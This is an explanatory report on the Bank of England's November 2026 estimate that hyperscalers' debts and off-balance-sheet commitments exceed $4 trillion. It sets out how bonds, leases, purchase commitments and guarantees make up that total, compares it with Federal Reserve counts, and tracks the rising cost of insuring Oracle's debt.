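# The Bank of England's $4 trillion estimate of AI data-centre companies' debts and commitments

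## What the Bank of England counted and how it described the figure

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, estimated that hyperscalers owe or have promised to pay more than $4 trillion in total. Hyperscalers are companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, that build and run very large data centres and use or rent out the computing power. AI needs a great deal of that power, and hyperscalers pay for the expansion partly from earnings, partly by borrowing and partly by signing long contracts with landlords and suppliers.

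The Bank's $4 trillion estimate combines the companies' existing debt with rent they have agreed to pay, goods and services they have contracted to buy, and money they would owe if certain other parties failed to pay. Accounting rules keep many of these commitments out of a company's reported debt, so the estimate is higher than the total debt the companies report.

### The committee behind the estimate

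The estimate comes from the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). A Financial Stability Report (FSR) is a central bank's regular report on risks to the financial system. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which identifies and acts on risks to the whole UK financial system, must by law publish one twice each calendar year, and the report goes to Parliament. The July edition of the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists twelve members of the committee, including Governor Andrew Bailey, the deputy governors and the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial markets. A Treasury official attends without a vote.

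The FPC's tools apply to financial firms. For example, it sets the countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital that UK banks must hold, which it left at 2% in July. It has no say in how Microsoft or Meta pays for a data centre, but it is interested in the hyperscalers because they now use so much credit that trouble among them could spread to UK lenders and markets.

The $4 trillion figure is for monitoring risk, and no accounting standard defines it. The Bank had to decide which companies to include and which kinds of promise to add up, and other officials could reasonably decide differently. Earlier in November, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found about $3 trillion of commitments that do not count as debt on the balance sheets of seven companies, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

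### Recorded debt and off-balance-sheet commitments

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on a given day. A bond appears on it as soon as the company has the investors' money. A contract to pay for something that has not yet arrived usually stays off the balance sheet, even if it is binding, because both sides still have to do their part. If a tenant has signed a lease but the landlord has not yet handed over the building, the tenant has an off-balance-sheet commitment, meaning a binding promise of future payment that accounting rules do not yet record as a liability. Companies disclose many of these commitments in the notes to their accounts.

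Leases show how large the commitments outside a company's reported debt can be. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites figures from the rating agency Moody's, which counted $969 billion of future data-centre lease payments at the five largest US hyperscalers at the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that the companies had signed on buildings they had not yet taken over. That amount equalled 113% of the five companies' debt as Moody's measures it, but under US accounting rules none of it was on their balance sheets. The leases will move onto the balance sheets as the buildings open, without any new contracts or borrowing.

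Some commitments support debt that formally belongs to another company. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, published in March 2026 by the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks), describes a common arrangement in which a group of investors sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. The SPV buys or builds the data centre. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake, signs a long lease or a long-term agreement to buy computing capacity, and may add guarantees. The loan appears in the SPV's accounts, but the hyperscaler's commitments give lenders a reason to expect repayment.

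Suppose a hyperscaler has sold $10 billion of bonds and signed a 15-year lease, at $1 billion a year, on a data centre that opens next year. It has also ordered $5 billion of chips and guaranteed a partner's $2 billion loan.

| Obligation | Sum of payments | On the balance sheet today? | Who would receive the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $10 billion | Yes | Bondholders |
| Lease not yet commenced | $15 billion | No | The landlord |
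| Purchase commitment for chips | $5 billion | No | The chip maker |
| Guarantee of the partner's loan | $2 billion | At most a small part | The partner's lender, if the partner does not pay |

This hypothetical company's accounts show $10 billion of debt, but its debts and commitments total $32 billion. The Bank added up both for the real companies.

### The published figure and its method

*BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report that Morningstar carried on the day, gives the plainest version of the estimate: the "total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of hyperscalers now exceed $4 trillion". Other outlets put it at just over $4 trillion, which suggests that the Bank's number is close to $4 trillion rather than $4.5 trillion or more.

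EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) gives the fullest list of categories: debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy goods or services in future. A guarantee is a promise to pay if another party does not, or if a stated event happens. Backup facilities, which the Bank calls backstops, are promises to supply money or take over a contract if the expected source fails. Dow Jones mentions the same instruments, but as supports that hyperscalers provide to SPVs. The two accounts are consistent enough that the list looks reliable.

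The list of companies is much less certain. Faisal (2026) names Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, an article on the technology site Paktechstan. Dow Jones and EconoTimes name no companies for the total, and Faisal gives no source for the six. SpaceX is a surprising inclusion because it is better known for rockets, but Faisal reports that it had struck a $32 billion debt deal the week before to fund access to chips. The six are plausible but unconfirmed. Moody's counted five companies and the Federal Reserve seven, so there is no agreed list to check them against.

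Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) describes the $4 trillion as the product of the Bank's internal estimates. If so, the Bank's staff calculated the total themselves, and a reader would need their working to reproduce it. None of the press accounts gives the date of the underlying data, the source documents or the amount in each category, or explains how the staff treated payments due many years from now.

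The last of these could change the total substantially. The nominal value of a contract is the sum of its future payments. Its present value is smaller because it discounts each payment at an interest rate for the time until it is due. The invented company's lease has a nominal value of $15 billion. At an interest rate of 5%, with each year's rent due at the end of the year, its present value is about $10.4 billion. Using present value for the lease lowers the company's total from $32 billion to $27.4 billion, or by about a seventh. Moody's used undiscounted sums for its lease figures. The Bank may have done the same for commitments that it took from the notes to company accounts. But under accounting rules, companies record a lease at present value once it has begun, so a total that draws on both the balance sheet and the notes could easily mix the two measures.

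The total also depends, to a lesser extent, on the date of the accounts used. Hyperscalers report quarterly and have been signing contracts quickly, so a total from midsummer accounts would miss whatever they signed in the autumn. For the July edition, the Bank used data available on 25 June unless it stated otherwise, but the latest company accounts on that day may cover a quarter that ended some months before.

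On the press accounts alone, the categories are reasonably firm, but the six names rest on one weak source. The date, the documents and the choice of nominal or present value remain unknown. The note beneath the relevant chart and the data file may answer all of these questions. The Bank offered spreadsheets of the data behind most of its charts with the July edition, and the equivalent files are the best place to start checking the November total.

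### Whose exposure, and to what

EconoTimes, Radar Digital and Faisal all use the phrase "potential exposure" for the total. Here the exposure is the payments that the hyperscalers themselves have to make or might have to make. Readers who know some finance will misread "$4 trillion of exposure" as the amount banks and funds have at stake, because in banking an exposure is normally what a lender or investor could lose if a borrower fails. The Bank's phrase "potential future liabilities", in the passage Dow Jones quotes on off-balance-sheet arrangements, also suggests that the total refers to what the hyperscalers may owe. The word "potential" reflects that some payments are less certain than others. The invented company must repay its bonds whatever happens, but it owes rent only once the landlord delivers the building and pays out on the guarantee only if its partner defaults.

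The hyperscalers therefore do not owe lenders $4 trillion, though some of the coverage leaves that impression. The summary line on Faisal's article puts "AI financing" at more than $4 trillion. A Korean market report, 황 (2026), in *BOE "AI 빅테크 4조달러 규모 금융시스템 리스크"*, cites Bloomberg as saying the hyperscalers' links with the financial system amount to about $4 trillion. An order for chips is neither a loan nor, in itself, a link with the financial system. Investors have lent the invented company $10 billion of its $32 billion. The rest would go to a landlord, a chip maker and, in a bad case, the partner's lender.

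The looser reading still has some merit, because financial firms can lose money on commitments that are not loans to a hyperscaler. The landlord may well be an SPV that has borrowed heavily against the lease, and its lenders would then be relying on the hyperscaler's rent. The chip maker may also have lenders who are counting on the order. But what these lenders could lose is the amount they lent to the SPV or the chip maker, which need not match the rent or the price of the order and can't be worked out from the $4 trillion.

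The $4 trillion is the Bank's estimate of debts and commitments, not of expected losses, as EconoTimes and Radar Digital both point out. When a hyperscaler meets a commitment, it gets something in return, such as a building or a shipment of chips, and hopes to earn money with it. Someone loses only if the company cannot pay or if what it bought turns out to be worth less than it cost, and even then the loss is seldom the whole sum. The press accounts report a warning that the commitments could come under strain in a period of market stress or if people came to expect less revenue from AI, but they give no probability of default or forecast of losses. The Dow Jones report also mentions an unrelated loss of more than $4 trillion. Companies in the Nasdaq composite, a US share index, lost that much market value in the week before the FSR appeared, then recovered part of it.

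### From $5 trillion of spending to $4 trillion of obligations

A year earlier, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) noted that, by some industry estimates, spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over the following five years. The Bank expected hyperscalers to pay for much of this from their operating cash flows. About half would come from external sources, mostly as debt, which implies about $2.5 trillion of external funding. The $5 trillion figure probably comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which estimated $5.2 trillion of capital spending by 2030 on data centres able to handle AI work. *All chips in!*, a Bank of England staff note of October 2025, had cited that estimate.

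The two totals measure different things, so they do not show that four-fifths of the expected spending is now under contract. The December number was a forecast of spending over five years by everyone who builds AI infrastructure. The November number covers only hyperscalers' obligations at one moment. It includes debt from before the boom and may include rent due long after 2030. It excludes spending that companies plan but have not yet signed contracts for.

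In December 2025 the Bank was mostly worried about future risks. In a passage that The Edge Singapore quoted, it wrote that AI financing was "reaching an inflection point" and that material credit losses on AI lending could spill over into wider credit conditions, including in the UK. The FPC said a fall in asset prices could lead to losses on lending because AI companies were building closer links with credit markets and with one another.

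By July 2026, AI companies' use of credit markets had "accelerated rapidly", according to the Bank of England, and had spread across public markets, structured finance and private credit (loans from funds and other non-bank lenders that are not traded on public markets). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) called the pace of investment historically unprecedented. It devoted a chapter to AI's effects on the economy and the financial system, including a section on the growing role of debt, and set out a framework for monitoring those effects. It began to worry about the form of the borrowing as well as the amount, warning that "increasing complexity and opacity in debt structures" could add to the risks. However, it saw little evidence that AI companies were crowding other businesses or governments out of funding markets.

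*'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026) reported that on 1 October the Bank pointed to about $450 billion of AI debt issued so far that year. That figure still covered new borrowing over a period. The November total instead measures outstanding obligations, including contracts that a count of new debt leaves out. It appeared alongside a forecast that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026.

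In November the Bank of England described the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The word "circular", which was not in the July summary, refers to arrangements in which a supplier funds a customer that has committed to buy from it, so that the supplier's sales depend partly on its own money. The Bank also used firmer wording about the risks. In July it said that complexity and opacity "could increase" them. In November it said that the expansion of AI financing "is also contributing" to deeper connections across the global financial system, which make stress in one area more likely to spread to another. The FPC had also become more concerned about competition for funds, and now thought that AI investment might be pushing up real interest rates around the world by adding to the demand for capital.

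The FPC judged that the UK financial system had been resilient and that the recent swings in AI share prices had done limited damage in other markets. However, it said that off-balance-sheet arrangements make it harder to assess whether companies could service their potential future liabilities. The same opacity affects the $4 trillion estimate, because the Bank's staff had to count those arrangements to reach it. An outsider who wants to check the total has to start with the companies' debt, which they report most fully.

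## The debt: bonds and loans the companies have issued

Hyperscalers must report their debt on their balance sheets, so debt is the easiest part of the $4 trillion to check. It consists of bonds, bank loans and commercial paper (short-term notes that companies sell to borrow for up to about nine months).

### What belongs in the count

The six companies on Faisal's list all have shares that trade in the US, so each files accounts every quarter with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The balance sheet shows debt due within a year under current liabilities, sometimes on several lines, and the rest as long-term debt. Counting only the long-term line gives too low a total. A note later in the filing gives more detail on the bonds, loans and commercial paper. It also describes credit lines that banks have agreed to provide, which do not count as debt until the company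 draws the money. Some companies report finance leases, which work much like a loan to buy the asset, within their debt or next to it. These belong with the other leases, so including them in the debt total as well would count them twice.

Accounts generally show a bond at close to its face value, the sum the company must repay, and not at its market price. The two can be far apart. In November 2025 a $3.5 billion, 30-year Oracle bond was trading at 65 cents on the dollar, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). Investors therefore valued it at about $2.3 billion, but Oracle still owed $3.5 billion. (A price that low does not have to mean that investors expect a default, because long bonds with low interest rates lose value whenever market rates rise.)

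Recorded debt also leaves out future interest. If the invented company in the previous section pays 5% a year on its $10 billion of bonds for ten years, it will pay investors $15 billion in all, but its balance sheet shows $10 billion. An undiscounted lease figure, by contrast, includes every payment. This difference is probably one reason the Federal Reserve describes its figures for leases and guarantees as "not directly comparable" with debt.

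Anyone checking the total also has to choose between gross debt, which is all that a company has borrowed, and net debt, which subtracts its cash and sometimes its easily sold investments. 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, puts Oracle's long-term debt at $149 billion and its cash at $31.3 billion, which makes its net debt about $118 billion. Gross debt suits a total of what companies owe, since a company with cash still has to repay its bonds, while net debt is more useful for judging whether a company can pay. The Bank of England probably used gross debt, because Dow Jones and EconoTimes mention no deduction for cash when they report its total, though neither report confirms this.

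### Recorded debt by company

News reports mostly cover new bond sales, so for most of the six companies the recorded debt has to come from their filings. The table lists the balance-sheet date to look for and the figures that news reports do give.

| Company | Last quarter-end before the Bank's report | Reported figure | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 30 September 2026 | About $20 billion of new bonds in 2026 | 22 July 2026 |
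| Amazon | 30 September 2026 | About $53 billion of new bonds in 2026 | 22 July 2026 |
| Meta | 30 September 2026 | New bonds in 2026, no amount given | 22 July 2026 |
| Microsoft | 30 September 2026 | – | – |
| Oracle | 31 August 2026 | $149 billion of long-term debt; about $25 billion of new bonds in 2026 | 22 July 2026 |
| SpaceX | 30 September 2026 | $32 billion debt deal | November 2026 |

Oracle's long-term debt grew by more than half over a financial year, from $96 billion to $149 billion. The second figure is probably for 31 May 2026, when Oracle's financial year ended.

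The best figure for the companies' combined debt comes from the Federal Reserve, although its list differs from the Bank's. It covers Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, plus the chip companies Broadcom and Nvidia, and leaves out SpaceX. Fed Governor Michael Barr said in a speech on 16 November that the seven largest AI firms' debt "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end", according to Lichtenberg's *Fed’s first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the debt was already above $800 billion in the second quarter. Barr's own words are the better evidence, and EconoTimes may have attached his forecast to the last date on the Fed's chart.

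The seven companies' recorded debt is around $800 billion, roughly a fifth of the Bank's $4 trillion. Oracle alone owes nearly a fifth of the $800 billion. Replacing the two chip companies with SpaceX would probably not change the total much.

### The Bank's forecast for 2026

The Bank expects hyperscalers' AI-related bond issuance to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, which implies that they issued roughly $150 billion or less in 2025. The 2026 figure is the amount borrowed over the year, whereas recorded debt is the amount owed on a given day. New bonds increase recorded debt only if they exceed repayments. Most of the $305 billion will be included in the companies' recorded debt at the end of the year, so adding it to that debt would count most of it twice.

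Other estimates make the forecast look reasonable. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Including SpaceX could easily bring that above $305 billion. 中财网 reported that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion of AI-related debt by late July and attributed about 40% of it to hyperscalers. At that pace, about $196 billion in under seven months, hyperscalers would borrow around $350 billion in the full year. However, Goldman's count may include loans as well as bonds. The amounts in the table for Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle total only $98 billion, half of Goldman's figure for hyperscalers, so either Meta and others must have borrowed a great deal or the company figures leave out some debt sales.

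The Bank puts the $305 billion at about 8% of investment-grade issuance, which is debt that rating agencies place in their safer categories. EconoTimes specifies that the 8% refers to issuance worldwide. The implied market size of about $3.8 trillion a year supports this, because it is too large for US companies alone.

According to Morningstar, the Bank also said that the "broader ecosystem" of hyperscalers, chip makers and data-centre operators was borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including the UK. The Bank did not make this claim about hyperscalers alone. The comparison covers annual borrowing, not total debt. The UK government's total debt is roughly £3 trillion, several times what the hyperscalers have on their balance sheets.

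The bank JPMorgan calculated in September that AI companies' debt equalled 68% of the US Treasury's new long-term borrowing so far in 2026, according to *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026). The percentage depends on whether "new" borrowing includes bonds sold to replace old ones. Governments sell many such bonds, and if JPMorgan left them out, AI debt is a much smaller share of all the bonds that investors have to buy.

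### Why the Federal Reserve's figures are higher

The Fed counted more than $680 billion of new debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, over twice the $305 billion the Bank forecast for the whole year. It counted $130 billion in all of 2023. The Fed's and the Bank's figures differ mainly because the Bank's covers only hyperscalers, while the Fed counts debt by its purpose, so it can include borrowing by data-centre developers and the project companies that hyperscalers support.

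The Fed's count also includes more than ordinary bonds. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that investment-grade technology companies still issue most of the debt that pays for advanced computing, but that the mix now includes structured credit and project finance. Structured credit is securities backed by a pool of payments, and project finance is lending that relies on the income from one project. The Fed included public deals and securities sold under Rule 144A, which lets large institutions trade debt that the borrower has not registered for sale to the public. It left out private placements under Section 4(a)(2) of US securities law, in which a borrower sells debt directly to a few investors.

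Two other counts show how much depends on the definition.

| Source of count | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Over $305 billion | All of 2026 (forecast) | Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds |
| Goldman Sachs | $489 billion | 2026 to late July | AI-related debt, about 40% from hyperscalers |
| Market estimate | $599 billion | 2026 to late November | AI-related debt worldwide, including high-yield debt, leveraged loans and private debt |
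| Federal Reserve | Over $680 billion | To October 2026 | Debt tied to advanced computing, without Section 4(a)(2) placements |

The $599 billion figure appears in 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), which gives $226 billion for all of 2025. This estimate is about $80 billion lower than the Fed's, even though it includes private debt and runs a month later. The Fed must therefore treat more borrowing as AI-related, perhaps including debt that a technology company raised for general use. The Bank's own figure of about $450 billion for 1 October is lower than Goldman's for July, so timing cannot explain the difference. In June the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast more than $570 billion for the whole year, according to Austin Globe's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. Both Morgan Stanley's forecast and the $599 billion count put AI borrowing at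 more than double its 2025 level.

The Fed's and the Bank's percentages differ more than their dollar amounts. The Fed found that advanced computing accounted for about 31% of investment-grade debt issued by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Bank's figure for hyperscalers is 8%. Most of the gap arises because the two percentages are shares of markets of different sizes.

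The Bank's 8% and the Fed's 31% are compatible because the Fed's figure appears to be a share of a much smaller market. The Fed leaves out banks and other financial companies, which sell a large share of the world's bonds, and it probably counts mainly the US market. EconoTimes puts investment-grade AI-related bond issuance at about $368 billion. If the Fed used a similar number to calculate its 31%, its market totals about $1.2 trillion, and the Bank's $305 billion would be about a quarter of that. Even if the Fed used the full $680 billion, its market would total only about $2.2 trillion, compared with the Bank's $3.8 trillion. The Bank's percentage is better for judging the effect on bond markets worldwide, while the Fed's shows how much of the borrowing by highly rated companies outside finance is now related to AI.

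The Fed's estimate of more than $1.1 trillion of outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing is a stock, like the $800 billion, but neither figure contains the other. The Fed's figure covers many borrowers but only debt tied to advanced computing, while the $800 billion is everything seven companies have borrowed, for any purpose. Rebuilding the Bank's total requires the companies' own recorded debt. The Fed's figure also includes debt owed by developers and project companies, whose income often comes from hyperscalers' leases. The Bank's total already includes those leases, so using the Fed's figure would count some of the money twice.

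If the $680 billion covers the same kinds of debt as the $1.1 trillion, borrowers issued about 60% of the outstanding debt in 2026, and few have had to refinance it yet. The true amount is larger than $1.1 trillion because the Fed could not fully measure private credit. Goldman counted nearly $200 billion of data-centre deals in private markets between the start of 2025 and July 2026.

### Why companies with large cash flows borrow

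The Fed found that, until this year, strong cash flows reduced the hyperscalers' need to issue debt. But the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the telecoms boom of the 1990s, and even very profitable companies struggle to pay for that much from a single year's income. In January, economists at the Bank for International Settlements argued in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that the size of the expected investment would force AI companies to shift from cash flows to debt.

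A company also issues bonds because it pays for chips and buildings before customers pay to use them. It could sell new shares instead, but then existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the business. A highly rated company can usually borrow cheaply enough to make debt the more attractive choice.

Oracle has had less choice. Its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had turned negative by July, according to 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. In February it announced that, as well as borrowing, it would raise about $25 billion from shares in 2026. Investors welcomed the news, and its $25 billion bond sale the next day drew record demand, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026).

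The Bank expects AI companies' financing needs to grow again in 2027, and expects the companies to raise money in more markets, including leveraged finance (lending to companies that already have a lot of debt) and private credit. Large technology companies are also selling more bonds in euros. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) has a section on this trend.

### Ratings, maturities and Oracle's credit spread

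Investors consider some hyperscalers much safer borrowers than others. At the end of 2025, the rating agency S&P rated Microsoft AAA, its top rating, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in the AA range just below. In July 2026 it cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, and said it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would need to spend up front on AI. One more downgrade by S&P would make its rating of Oracle high-yield, or "junk". Such a downgrade would matter beyond Oracle because about $117 billion of its bonds were in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate debt in July, more than for any other company outside finance.

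Maturities vary within companies as well as between them. Oracle has bonds due in 2031 and others that run for 30 years. A 30-year bond fixes the interest cost, but the company will still be repaying it long after today's chips are obsolete. Shorter debt has to be refinanced sooner, at whatever rate lenders then demand. Two companies with equal debt can therefore have very different repayments due over the next few years, which their filings list by year.

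A company's credit spread, the extra interest it pays above a government bond of similar length, is the clearest sign of how risky investors think it is. Markets also price this risk through credit default swaps (CDS), which work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Traders quote the premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, of the amount insured. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited the CDS prices of AI companies that relied on debt as an early warning sign, and Oracle's CDS price has since risen much further.

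| Date | Oracle five-year CDS, basis points |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 36 |
| Mid-November 2025 | 80 |
| Early December 2025 | 128 |
| 11 December 2025 | 139 |
| 27 March 2026 | 198 |
| Mid-July 2026 | 198 |
| 25 November 2026 | 356 |
| 4 December 2026 | 385 |

The figures for June and early December 2025 come from *Oracle Credit Fear Gauge Hits Highest Since 2009 on AI Bubble Fears*, and the one for 11 December from a Reuters report by Cooper. The two latest are from 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) and BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. Several data companies compile these prices, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the overall rise is far too large to be explained by differences between compilers. Insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $36,000 a year in June 2025 and about $385,000 a year on 4 December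 2026.

Dividing the premium by the share of the debt that lenders would lose in a default, which traders often assume is 60%, gives a rough annual probability of default. A premium of 385 basis points implies about 6.4% a year, or roughly a 27% chance of default within five years. The June 2025 price implied about 3%.

These percentages probably overstate what investors expect, because sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk. Heavy demand for protection can also push up the premium even if Oracle's finances have not changed. Banks that had made construction loans linked to Oracle were buying its CDS to protect themselves, according to Treasury & Risk (2025). Trading in the contracts reached about $9.2 billion in the ten weeks to 5 December 2025, up from $410 million in the same period a year earlier.

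But hedging cannot be the whole explanation, because investors also want much more interest to hold Oracle's bonds. Oracle bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47% on 4 December. Part of that reflects government bond yields, which the Bank of England said were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, but a large part is specific to Oracle. The latest jump in yield followed reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a major Oracle customer, had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% that day.

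Duprey (2026) reported in *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* that SpaceX's default insurance also reached a record price in late November. Credit traders were treating both companies like junk-rated borrowers despite their investment-grade ratings. The Bank found that spreads had widened more generally for lower-rated borrowers linked to AI.

One company's borrowing plans can also affect another's borrowing costs. Bank of America analysts told clients in a note, described by Fortune (2026), that the spread on Meta's bonds fell by about three basis points after Oracle set a limit in February on its 2026 borrowing. Investors had worried about how many new bonds they would have to absorb, and Oracle's limit removed some of that uncertainty.

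## Leases and purchase commitments

Recorded debt makes up about $800 billion of the Bank of England's $4 trillion estimate, so most of the total must come from contracts. The largest are leases on data centres that landlords have not yet handed over, and purchase commitments for chips, servers, electricity and rented computing. These commitments are harder to add up than debt because each company defines them differently.

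### How a lease reaches the balance sheet

A company that signs a data-centre lease in 2026 may not get the building until 2029. Until then, the future rent appears only in a note to its accounts, as a plain sum of all the payments.

The lease commences when the landlord makes the building available. Sean (2026) writes in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, an explainer from the newsletter Second Order, that for a data centre this means handover, with the building finished, the cooling working and the power on. On that day the tenant records a lease liability equal to the present value of the rent, and an asset of about the same size for its right to use the building. Each rent payment then covers some interest and reduces the liability, much like a mortgage payment.

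David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at Moody's, rejected the view that companies hide debt by leaving leases that have not begun in the notes to their accounts. In a statement to Fortune (2026), he argued that the companies "have not yet received the services to trigger this liability". This describes the rules fairly, but a tenant that has signed a lease usually cannot simply cancel it, and rating agencies already take some account of such leases.

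US accounting rules divide leases into two types. A finance lease is similar to a purchase, for example because it lasts for most of the building's useful life. Any other lease is an operating lease. Both create a liability on the balance sheet, but companies often include finance leases in their reported capital spending, and some investors count only finance leases as debt.

Whether a lease is a finance lease or an operating lease can depend on the building's estimated life. At the start of its 2027 financial year, in July 2026, Microsoft raised the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease now covers 60% of a building's estimated life instead of all of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases. The change lowers its reported capital spending for calendar 2026 from roughly $190 billion to roughly $175 billion, according to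 the news site BTW Media, although its investment plans have not changed. A measure of Microsoft's obligations that includes only finance leases will also grow more slowly.

A data-centre contract contains a lease only if the customer controls the use of a particular asset, such as one hall. If the supplier promises computing capacity and can choose which machines provide it, the customer is buying a service, and the contract belongs with purchase commitments. Companies have to judge which kind of contract they have. PayPal has included data centres among its leases, while its competitor Block has treated the cost of similar facilities as a product development expense, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026). Two hyperscalers could rent the same amount of computing and report it under different headings, so a company with a low lease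 figure may still have large commitments.

### Finding the lease figures in a filing

US-listed companies file a Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of their financial year and a longer Form 10-K after the fourth. The lease figure is usually one sentence or line in the notes, and where it appears varies.

| Company | Where the figure appears | When the leases start |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Lease note, below the table of payments by year | Financial years 2027 to 2034 |
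| Meta | Commitments note | Late 2026 to 2036 |
| Alphabet | Below the table of future lease payments | 2026 to 2031 |
| Amazon | One line in the commitments table | No range; payments split by year |
| Oracle | Under "additional lease commitments" | Autumn 2026 to financial year 2029 |

The total for leases in Microsoft's June 2025 accounts depends on which figures are added. For finance leases that had already begun, Microsoft listed $60.5 billion of future payments and subtracted $14.3 billion of "imputed interest", the part of the rent that discounting removes, to reach a liability of $46.2 billion. For operating leases, the payments were $25.5 billion and the liability was $22.9 billion. Microsoft listed another $92.7 billion for leases that had not yet begun, without subtracting interest. Adding that to the two liabilities gives $161.7 billion, which mixes present and nominal values.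 Using nominal values throughout gives $178.7 billion.

Meta's note is worth reading closely because it puts leases and purchase commitments next to each other. In the March 2026 version, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), the lease paragraph begins "In addition to the lease liabilities that are included on our balance sheet". The figure therefore excludes leases that have begun, and can be added to the recorded liabilities without double counting.

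Meta's lease commitments rose from $182.88 billion in March to $355.73 billion by 30 September. In March they covered data centres, colocations (space in a data centre that other tenants share) and some network infrastructure. By September Meta had added energy-related infrastructure, so the figure now includes some of the equipment that powers the buildings.

Meta's leases start at various points up to 2036 and run for anything from just over a year to 30 years. Meta's disclosure does not break the rent down by year, so an outsider can only estimate the present value. BTW Media notes that Microsoft's disclosure leaves out its leases' landlords and locations, the amount starting each year and the share that depends on conditions. The last omission matters most for the $4 trillion estimate, because a tenant may be able to leave a lease if the landlord fails to meet its conditions.

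### How purchase commitments work

When a hyperscaler orders servers for delivery in 2028, it reports the order as a purchase commitment in the notes to its financial statements. On delivery, it counts the servers as capital spending and records them as an asset, with any unpaid bill as a liability. Once the servers are ready for use, the company starts to depreciate them, spreading their cost over their useful life.

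A company records the cost of electricity and rented computing as it uses them, so they never become assets, and the only liability is the latest unpaid bill. A 20-year power contract can therefore stay off the balance sheet until it ends, whereas a 20-year lease goes on the balance sheet when the company receives the leased asset. The BIS calls long-term commitments to buy or reserve power and computing "capacity offtake agreements".

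Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer must pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. Suppose a company agrees to buy $100 million of electricity a year for 20 years, with a minimum of 80%. It expects to spend $2 billion in total but has committed to only $1.6 billion, because it would owe $80 million a year even if its data centre stood idle.

Suppliers want these terms because they also have to invest before they are paid. A power company may have to build a plant, and a chip maker may have to reserve factory space years ahead. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) notes that Microsoft tells investors it may have to sign long-term purchase commitments to get scarce supplies.

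Alphabet's energy agreements run for three to 26 years, and their obligations, which extend to 2054, will outlast several generations of chips. Most have take-or-pay minimums and substantial termination fees. The buyer can end an agreement by paying the fee, so if the fee is smaller than the remaining payments, the buyer could end up paying less than the full sum in the notes.

Ordinary purchase orders are easier to get out of, because a company can often cancel an order for standard equipment before delivery, perhaps after paying for work the supplier has already done. Amazon leaves open orders for its normal operations out of its reported commitments because it can generally cancel them. Meta counts only contracts that it cannot cancel. Alphabet reports two totals. The total in the notes to its financial statements is $802.1 billion and covers commitments with more than a year left to run.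 The total in management's discussion of the results is $924.4 billion, and most of the extra $122.3 billion is open purchase orders.

The companies also treat uncertain amounts differently. When the amount due under a contract can vary, Meta and Amazon count only the minimum, while Alphabet counts the maximum. Suppose a contract obliges the buyer to take at least $8 billion of memory chips and allows it to take up to $10 billion at an agreed price. Meta or Amazon would report $8 billion, and Alphabet would report $10 billion. Neither choice is wrong, but Alphabet's total includes money it may never spend.

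Meta's purchase commitments, listed separately from its leases, came to $454.52 billion on 30 September. They are mostly for cloud computing from other companies, servers and network equipment, electricity for data centres, and hardware for Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division. About $45.85 billion falls due in the last quarter of 2026, $121.41 billion in 2027 and $287.26 billion in later years.

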